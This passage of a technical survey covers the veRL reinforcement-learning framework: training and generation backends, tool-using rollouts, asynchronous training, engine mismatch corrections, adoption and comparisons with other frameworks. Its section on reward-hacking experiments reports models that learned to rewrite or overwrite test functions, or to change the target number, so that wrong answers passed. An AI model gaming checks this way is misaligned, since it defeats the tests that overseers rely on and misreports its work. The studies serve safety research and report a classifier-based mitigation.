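FSDP runs a model's ordinary PyTorch code, so it can train a new model on the day of its release, whereas Megatron-LM first needs an adapted version of each model. FSDP is therefore the easy choice for small or very new models, and Megatron-LM suits large mixture-of-experts models. The developers assigned the speed ratings themselves and give no measurements.

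All training backends offer the same methods to the rest of veRL. `forward_backward_batch` computes the loss and gradients, `optimizer_step` changes the weights, and `get_per_tensor_param` exports them for generation. A developer who adds an engine implements these methods without changing the training loop. Version 0.6 had a prototype of this interface that worked only for supervised fine-tuning, and version 0.8 deprecated the older FSDP and Megatron-LM code in favour of the interface. The documentation now has pages for two more backends, Automodel and TorchTitan.

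For generation, veRL supports vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The choice often depends on the hardware and the kind of training. On AMD GPUs, for instance, veRL's developers have validated vLLM, while SGLang support is still in progress.

### From batches to a server

veRL originally gave each generation process a share of the prompts and waited for the whole batch to finish. This suits single answers, but an agent alternates between writing text and waiting for tools. One conversation may need a web search while another is ready for its next turn, and a batch call has no good way to handle the two separately.

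Version 0.7, from January 2026, removed batch generation and made a model server the default. Each conversation sends its own requests, and the server adds them to the work already running on the GPU. While one conversation waits for a tool, the GPU keeps generating text for the others. veRL also no longer has to modify the generation engine's internals, which makes new engines easier to add.

### One rollout with a tool

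A class called AgentLoop manages the exchange between the model, the server and the tools. Version 0.5 introduced it as a beta feature in July 2025. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the squares of all primes below 100, and the model can run Python code:

1. The loop converts the prompt and a description of the tool into tokens and sends them to the server.
2. The model writes 80 tokens that end in a tool call with a short program.
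3. The loop finds the call, runs the program in a sandbox and gets back 65796.
4. It converts this result into 10 tokens, appends them to the conversation and sends everything to the server as a new request.
5. The model writes 30 more tokens with its final answer. They contain no tool call, so the loop ends, and the reward function compares the answer with the correct one.

The rollout now has 120 tokens after the prompt, but the actor generated only 110 of them. A mask marks the actor's tokens with 1 and the tool's with 0, and the loss skips the tokens marked 0. Reinforcement learning should change the probabilities of tokens the actor sampled, and the tool's output isn't among them. Without the mask, a correct answer would also reward the actor for predicting the sandbox's output, and the actor might learn to invent results. A search tool can return thousands of tokens of web text, which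 would account for most of the loss under `token-mean` if they weren't masked.

The training code also has to keep the exact tokens the model generated. Suppose the vocabulary contains `un`, `lock` and `unlock`, and the model generates `un` followed by `lock`. If the code saves the conversation as text and tokenises it again, it may get the single token `unlock`. The update would then change the probability of a token the model never sampled, and the stored probabilities of all later tokens would be one position off.

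Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into one text, can cause a similar problem. Some templates for reasoning models delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so the rebuilt conversation lacks text that was in the actor's context when it generated later turns. Appending new tokens to the old ones, as in step 4, avoids both errors. However, the deployed model may still use the template that deletes old reasoning, in which case its context will differ from the one it had in training.

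ReTool, an agent project built on veRL, trains models to run code while they solve mathematics problems. The search team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used ReTool's recipe in a run described in *Recipe: Fully Async Policy Trainer*, part of veRL's documentation. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for six epochs on ReTool's example conversations, which taught it the format for tool calls. It then trained the model on 32 NVIDIA H20 GPUs with DAPO's algorithm and problems, allowing up to 16 model turns per answer. Accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 30 attempts, rose from 10.8% to 20.6%. The team didn't compare this with a run without the tool, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on running code.

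### Waiting for the longest answer

In synchronous training, a batch takes as long as its longest answer. Suppose eight copies of the actor share a batch. Seven finish in two minutes, but one needs ten because of a single very long answer. The other seven are idle for eight minutes each, which wastes 56 of the eight copies' combined 80 minutes, or 70%. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* points out that a few slow rollouts can idle hundreds of GPUs on large clusters.

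Adding GPUs doesn't solve this, because more copies of the actor can't speed up a single answer. Meituan's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answers of up to 28,000 tokens. A synchronous step took 365 seconds on 64 GPUs and 356 seconds on 128, so doubling the number of GPUs saved only 9 seconds.

One-step-off-policy training puts generation and training on separate GPUs. While the trainer works on one batch, the generator produces the next with the weights from the previous step. veRL's developers expect this to be 20–40% faster than synchronous training. In a test with Megatron-LM, described in an older veRL guide, the total time fell from 18 hours 21 minutes to 13 hours 6 minutes. Training on a batch still can't start until the whole batch is generated, so a very long answer can delay the whole process.

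Fully asynchronous training removes the fixed batch. The generator puts each finished sample (one prompt with all its answers) into a queue, and the trainer starts an update round as soon as the queue holds enough samples. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, the trainer took 128 prompts at a time and sent new weights to the generator after every four rounds, or 512 prompts.

The `staleness_threshold` setting limits how far the generator can run ahead, measured as a proportion of samples rather than in weight updates. With a threshold of 0.5, the generator may produce up to 1.5 × 512 = 768 prompts' worth of answers before the next weight transfer. If the trainer uses 512 of them, 256 remain in the queue, and the generator may add only 512 in the next period. With a threshold of 0, the generator stops at 512 and waits for new weights. Even then the data isn't perfectly fresh, because the trainer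 updates the actor several times between transfers. Meituan's team recommends values below 1, since higher ones may hurt the model.

Long answers can also delay the weight transfer. With partial rollouts, the generator interrupts unfinished answers, loads the new weights and continues where it left off. The beginning and end of an answer may then come from different versions of the actor. veRL keeps the probability each token had when the generator produced it, so the loss can still compare every token with the version that generated it.

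With separate GPUs, the weights also have to cross the network. veRL's checkpoint engine transfers them through a common interface, using NVIDIA's NCCL library for broadcasts and NIXL for direct transfers between machines. In Meituan's tests, the engine cut the transfer time for Qwen3-235B-A22B from 58.6 to 23.7 seconds, with 64 GPUs on each side.

The team compared fully asynchronous training with synchronous training on the same number of H20 GPUs:

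| Model | GPUs | Synchronous | Fully asynchronous | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32 | 89 h 5 min | 33 h 26 min | 2.66× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 41 h 32 min | 21 h 40 min | 1.92× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 128 | 40 h 48 min | 17 h 22 min | 2.35× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 128 | 59 h 39 min | 34 h 41 min | 1.72× |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReTool's recipe | 32 | 22 h 28 min | 14 h 4 min | 1.60× |

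The times are for 400 steps, except for the ReTool run, which lasted 200. The 30-billion-parameter model was limited to 8,000 tokens per answer, so asynchronous training had less waiting to remove. Its GPUs were also badly divided, with 96 for generation and only 32 for training. In each step the trainer waited 22 seconds for samples and then spent 207 seconds on the update.

Some of the speedup comes from skipping a computation rather than from overlapping the work. In the synchronous run on 128 GPUs, the training engine spent 54 seconds of each step recomputing the probabilities of the generated tokens. The asynchronous runs used the generator's own values instead. If the synchronous run had done the same, the speedup per step would have been about 2.0× instead of 2.4×.

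The team also varied the threshold on 128 GPUs. A threshold of 0 gave a speedup of about 1.6×, 0.1 gave 2.0×, and both 0.3 and 0.5 gave about 2.35×, so there is little reason to go beyond 0.3 in this setting.

Asynchronous training seems to preserve accuracy, though the evidence is thin. On 128 GPUs, the synchronous run peaked at 35.7% on AIME 2024 and the asynchronous one at 35.2%. But the run with a staleness threshold of 0 peaked at only 28.4%, even though it used fresher data than the other asynchronous runs. If single runs can differ this much for no obvious reason, they can't rule out that stale data lowers accuracy by a few points.

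### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Even with identical weights, the generation and training engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they add numbers in different orders and the order affects rounding. Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that this training-inference mismatch makes even synchronous training off-policy, since the answers aren't sampled from exactly the probabilities that the trainer computes.

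Their correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by

$$w_t=\min\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{rollout}}},\,C\right)$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{rollout}}$ are the probabilities from the training and generation engines. Suppose $C=2$. A token with probability 0.10 in the generation engine and 0.12 in the training engine gets a weight of 1.2. It counts for more because the generation engine samples it less often than the training engine would. A token with probabilities 0.01 and 0.05 would get a weight of 5, but the cap reduces this to 2. Without a cap the correction would be right on average, but a few tokens with huge weights could dominate an update. The cap accepts a small bias to prevent that.

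veRL has built in this correction. Its developers (2025) used it with $C=2$ when they tested generation in FP8, a one-byte number format, with Qwen3-8B-Base on eight H100 GPUs. Such formats make generation cheaper but also increase the mismatch.

Another approach is to make the two engines compute exactly the same numbers. In May 2026 the veRL project released vexact, a generation engine that shares its model definition with FSDP. It uses batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines whose result for one sequence doesn't depend on the other sequences in the batch.

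ByteDance's study of vexact, summarised in vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), found that mismatch alone can destabilise GRPO and that corrections such as importance sampling are sensitive to their settings. *IsoExec* also describes a GLM-5.2 training run by Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. With exactly matching engines, clipping discarded no tokens and training stayed stable.

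Matching the engines exactly can't remove staleness, since an asynchronous trainer still learns from answers that older weights produced. In *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that importance sampling corrects for staleness well once the engines match, because the change from one version of the weights to the next is fairly smooth, whereas the mismatch between engines fluctuates. Their method, REINFORCE Zero, from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, combines matching engines with uncapped importance weights. Training was stable for 20,000 updates, and in tool-use tasks the model still learned from samples 64 weight versions old. Training steps ran at 2.40 times the rate of synchronous training with the same matched engines.

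Researchers disagree about how much exact matching slows generation. Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, calls it impractical because it would make generation much slower. Shen and colleagues report that it reduces generation throughput by only 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which considerably weakens that objection, at least for models that have already been adapted.

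Ryabinin's alternative adds a term to the update that cancels the persistent part of the bias between the engines. On models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters with low-precision generation, it matched or outperformed importance sampling, and its advantage grew with the mismatch. Corrections like these will probably remain useful for users who want to minimize the compute used for generation and can accept a mismatch between the engines.

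### The controller as a bottleneck

veRL's developers acknowledged in January 2026 that passing data through the single controller created a bottleneck. It is worst for images, video and audio, which take up far more space than text. They had tried passing the data through Ray's shared storage instead, but this performed poorly.

Their remedy is TransferQueue, a separate system that stores the data and delivers it to the workers. The controller now sends only instructions and short descriptions of the data, and each worker fetches the data it needs. This is close to the original HybridFlow design, in which answers bypassed the controller. Version 0.8 introduced a synchronous trainer with TransferQueue, and its release notes report a speedup of up to 2× for multimodal training on 128 GPUs. veRL's *TransferQueue Data System* reports an end-to-end gain of 49.1% on 128 H100s. Text-only training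 moves much less data and should benefit less.

The developers of Meshy, a competing framework, argue more broadly that a single controller obstructs asynchronous work. *Meshy* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes their alternative, in which all processes run the same program and have explicit roles. TransferQueue addresses only part of this objection, since one process still coordinates everything, but coordination involves few messages once the data takes another route. *Train with Single-Controller (Async GRPO and PPO)* describes a new asynchronous trainer from NVIDIA, still in beta, that also has one controller on top of TransferQueue. Generation and training run independently beneath that controller.

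veRL's own asynchronous code has changed since Meituan's measurements. A notice in veRL's documentation from 10 November 2026 moves the one-step-off trainer to the recipe repository, where it stays tied to version 0.9.1 and an older trainer called V0. For asynchronous training in the main library, the notice directs users to the newer V1 trainer. In VeRL-Omni, a sister project for image and video models, V1 is already the default and uses TransferQueue, according to *Diffusion V1 training*. The speedups in the table come from the earlier asynchronous trainer, so V1's may differ.

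## Who uses veRL and how it compares with other frameworks

veRL had been public for only a few months when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek showed that a pretrained model could learn to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, with a simple program that checks final answers as the reward function. Other researchers could try this without collecting human preferences or training a reward model. They still needed training software, and several groups chose veRL.

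### Three projects from 2025

TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan, Junjie Zhang and colleagues had put online by 24 January 2025, tested whether a small model could learn to reason this way on a toy problem. The problem was the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 29 from 3, 5 and 8 with 3 × 8 + 5. Pan's group trained base models from the Qwen2.5 series. The 0.5-billion-parameter model failed to learn to reason, but the 3-billion-parameter model learned to check its own attempts and search for alternatives. Training the larger model required two GPUs, and the group estimated that seeing the effect would cost under $30.

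The TinyZero group built its code on veRL and added scripts for the Countdown game. The project's README gives no accuracy figures, and Countdown is a narrow task, so TinyZero mainly showed that people could try this kind of reinforcement learning on a small budget.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, asked how widely the effect holds. DeepSeek had demonstrated it on a base model with 671 billion parameters, and most open reproductions used Qwen2.5. Zeng and colleagues ran GRPO on ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each trained on about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems, chosen to match its ability, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests for seven of the models:

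| Base model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 |

Some of the gain probably comes from better formatting, since base models often follow instructions badly or fail to stop generating text, but formatting is unlikely to explain all of it. Zeng and colleagues gave the base and trained versions of Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts per problem, and the share of problems solved at least once was still 13 to 30 percentage points higher for the trained version. With that many attempts, the base model should have got the format right some of the time.

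Longer answers didn't always contain better reasoning. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with checking or backtracking rose from almost zero to about half. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B did both before training and changed little. Mistral-7B often produced gibberish in several languages until it reached the length limit.

Zeng and colleagues adapted veRL's code and kept its default token-level loss. In their experiments, training was unstable with one or four answers per prompt, so veRL's default of one is a bad setting for GRPO. After 100 steps, accuracy was about 6 points higher with 32 answers per prompt than with 8.

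In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how much reinforcement learning can still improve models that already write long chains of reasoning. They started from two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. They collected about 105,000 mathematics problems and 13,700 coding problems, then removed those that the starting model always or never solved. This left 46% of the mathematics problems for the smaller model and 37% for the larger.

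| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 55.5 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | 39.2 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 73.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 37.6 | 47.6 | 57.2 | 63.0 |

The report's abstract gives the larger model an average gain of 15.0 points, but the scores in its results table work out to 9.8.

Skywork (2025) trained both models with a custom fork of veRL. The team replaced at least one important part, the program that checks mathematical answers. He et al. found that veRL's version accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones than Math-Verify, an open-source alternative. Such errors train the actor in the wrong direction by rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones.

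Later projects went beyond small models and mathematics. According to veRL's package page, Mind Lab used veRL in December 2025 to train a trillion-parameter model with GRPO on 64 H800 GPUs. Mind Lab needed so few GPUs because it used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. In August 2026 the veRL project released verl-vla, which trains models that control robots, in simulators and on real machines.

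### Experiments on reward hacking

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used veRL to study how reward hacking starts, where a model gets a high reward without doing the task. The paper turned the Countdown game into a coding task with a solution file and a test file. The model returns both, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything. Training rewarded the model for passing the test and for correct formatting. A separate check, not used in training, recorded whether the arithmetic was right.

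Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with GRPO, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the same GRPO training. The fine-tuning data included every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

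The kind of cheating suggests that the examples mattered. The fine-tuned Qwen model nearly always rewrote the test, one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without seeing examples, changed the target number instead. In another experiment, three small models began cheating earlier when 10% or 20% of their 2,000 fine-tuning examples showed cheating than when 5% did. That experiment had no version with zero cheating examples, so it can't separate their effect from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

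All the experiments ran on two NVIDIA A40 GPUs, and none took longer than 60 hours. This makes veRL practical for academic safety research, at least with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) made deeper changes to veRL in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's answers overwrite the function that tested them. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers passed only because they overwrote that function, compared with almost none after training without the loophole. The modified code could also save the model's internal activations during training, so that a simple classifier could check them for signs of cheating. When the trainer penalised the answers the classifier flagged, the final models didn't cheat at all, even though the classifier was right only about 80% of the time.

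### What the adoption figures show

veRL had 19,673 GitHub stars in March 2026, the most of the 16 libraries in a Hugging Face survey and more than twice the 8,952 of the runner-up, CoreWeave's ART. Stars show interest, but people who star a project may never run it. The survey covers only libraries built for asynchronous training, so its ranking leaves out two of veRL's main alternatives, OpenRLHF and Hugging Face's own TRL.

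veRL's package page lists more than 70 projects built with the library, in fields as varied as theorem proving, web search, speech synthesis and robot control. The projects register themselves. TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zoo and Skywork-OR1 are on the list, and their own publications confirm that they used veRL, so the list seems fairly reliable about who has used it. It doesn't include groups that tried veRL and gave up, and it doesn't show how many of the projects still use it.

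The same page lists dozens of organisations that have "adopted and contributed" to veRL, but doesn't separate those that use it from those that contribute to it. The list includes teams from Alibaba and NVIDIA, and both companies also develop competing frameworks.

ByteDance's own models are evidence that veRL can support industrial training. The project reports that ByteDance used it for Seed-Thinking-v1.5, which scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, and for a reasoning preview announced with Doubao-1.5-pro, which scored 70.0% on AIME. Both date from early 2025. But ByteDance's engineers know the code especially well and may have used internal additions, so outsiders can't assume they would get the same results with the public version.

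Hugging Face reports that its TRL library has 3 million downloads a month and has been used to train more than 130,000 public models. Automated systems that reinstall packages inflate download counts, and many people use TRL for methods other than reinforcement learning. Even so, these figures make it doubtful that veRL is the most widely used library for post-training in general, though it may well be the most popular one for large-scale reinforcement learning.

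### veRL and four alternatives

The 2024 HybridFlow benchmarks used baselines including OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner. OpenRLHF is still often compared with veRL, and NeMo-RL is NVIDIA's successor to NeMo-Aligner. The slime framework comes from THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University.

Hugging Face's survey is a good starting point for comparing these frameworks, although TRL developers wrote it to guide the design of their asynchronous trainer. Most of the comparison covers features that readers can check in the code, so bias is less of a concern than it would be in a speed test. The table below adds later information on veRL and TRL, and uses other sources for OpenRLHF. A dash means that we lack information, not that the framework lacks the feature.

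| Framework | Orchestration | Training backends | Largest models reported | Asynchronous training | LoRA | Ease of setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| veRL | Ray | FSDP, Megatron-LM, VeOmni and others | 671B, or 1 trillion with LoRA | yes | yes, with FSDP or Megatron-LM | flexible, but many engines and settings to choose |
| OpenRLHF | Ray | DeepSpeed | over 70B (2024) | – | yes (QLoRA) | simple interface for distributed runs |
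| TRL | Python script, with an optional vLLM server | FSDP or DeepSpeed | – | yes, since 2026 | yes | easy for Hugging Face users, less so for asynchronous training |
| NeMo-RL | Ray | FSDP2, Megatron-LM | over 100B (2025) | yes | partial (March 2026) | runs on anything from one GPU to thousands |
| slime | Ray | Megatron-LM | – | yes | no (March 2026) | needs model weights in Megatron's format |

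The OpenRLHF row is the most likely to be out of date because it relies largely on *OpenRLHF* (2024). That paper describes a framework that trains models with DeepSpeed (Microsoft's library for sharding models) and supports QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights. The model size for NeMo-RL comes from *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that gives no exact upper limit.

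TRL has changed the most since March 2026, when it still generated a whole batch before training on it. In Hugging Face's *Asynchronous GRPO*, a background worker collects answers from a vLLM server while the trainer updates the model. This trainer can spread a model over several GPUs only with FSDP2. To install it, users have to install vLLM first and then force the installation of the Transformers library, because the two require conflicting versions of other packages. Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* gives the same workaround for a newer trainer.

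For very large mixture-of-experts models, the training backend may matter more than anything else in the table. According to Hugging Face's survey, libraries that shard models with DeepSpeed's ZeRO gather every expert's weights for each forward pass. veRL, NeMo-RL and slime avoid this by using Megatron-LM's expert parallelism, which gives them a clear advantage for such models.

veRL also does well on LoRA, where the survey calls its support the most complete of the 16 libraries. For a 7-billion-parameter model, an asynchronous trainer normally has to send 14 GB of weights to the generation engine after an update. With LoRA at a typical size it can send only the trained matrices, about 50 MB. However, the survey found no documentation for applying LoRA to individual experts in veRL.

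### Speed tests by other groups

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a speed test of veRL and TRL that researchers ran to choose a framework for their own work. The test used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read both images and text. On an internal moderation task, veRL processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU and TRL 1,854, making veRL about 2.5 times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, veRL was about twice as fast, with 1,500 tokens per second per GPU to TRL's 730. The test predates TRL's asynchronous trainer.

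In most other tests veRL is the baseline that a new system has to beat. *RLHFSpec* (2025) describes a system built on veRL that speeds up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens at once, and the actor checks them together, which takes less time than generating them one by one. The developers measured these speedups for the whole training process on two datasets, LMSYS (conversations with chatbots) and GSM8K:

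| Baseline | Largest speedup, LMSYS | Largest speedup, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | 3.01× | 2.97× |
| veRL | 1.50× | 1.43× |
| veRL with ordinary speculative decoding | 1.37× | 1.35× |

Because RLHFSpec runs on veRL's code, the comparison with veRL mostly isolates the effect of the new method. The comparison with OpenRLHF depends more on the setup. According to RLHFSpec's developers, OpenRLHF couldn't move unused weights out of GPU memory, so it had to train in smaller pieces. The gap might be smaller on GPUs with more memory.

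Multiplying results like these doesn't give a reliable ranking. Sheng and colleagues found in 2024 that HybridFlow was on average 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF for PPO, and RLHFSpec was on average 1.47 times as fast as veRL on LMSYS. Together, these figures predict that RLHFSpec should be about 4.8 times as fast as OpenRLHF, but its developers measured at most 3.01 times. The tests used different software versions and workloads, and either can change a ratio considerably. For example, veRL went from 2 to 2.5 times as fast as TRL when only the dataset changed.

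Speed comparisons depend on the versions tested because all these frameworks change quickly. veRL's developers reported that version 0.3, from March 2025, was about 1.4 times as fast as earlier versions. A system 1.5 times as fast as the previous version would have been only about 7% faster than version 0.3.

Readers also need to know exactly how the testers configured veRL. In Meituan's tests, veRL's asynchronous trainer was 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast as its synchronous one, so another asynchronous system that beats the synchronous trainer may not beat the asynchronous one. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helpfully lists the optimisations it turned on for veRL, including removal of padding, dynamic batch sizes and continuous batching.

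### Choosing a framework

TRL is probably the best choice for someone who trains a small model on one machine and already uses Hugging Face's libraries. veRL may be twice as fast or more, but cutting a run from ten hours to four saves only six hours, and learning veRL's engines and configuration can easily take longer than that. TRL's simpler code also makes mistakes easier to find. veRL depends on Ray, which Hugging Face's survey describes as a heavy dependency, with its own scheduler, data store and dashboard, that not every team needs. veRL makes more sense when a team repeats such runs many times or pays for a large cluster.

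OpenRLHF suits teams that need several machines but want to run standard algorithms with little setup. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* names ease of use as OpenRLHF's main advantage. NeMo-RL is a natural choice for teams that already use NVIDIA's training software. slime offers less choice, with Megatron-LM as its only training backend and SGLang for generation. That is fine for a team that wants this combination to train a large model and doesn't need LoRA.

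veRL makes the most sense for researchers who want to change the algorithm, and for teams that expect to move between model sizes or engines. It doesn't require a large cluster, as TinyZero and *Countdown-Code* demonstrate with two GPUs each. Its users do have to check defaults such as the number of answers per prompt, test the reward function on their own data, and record the exact version they used.
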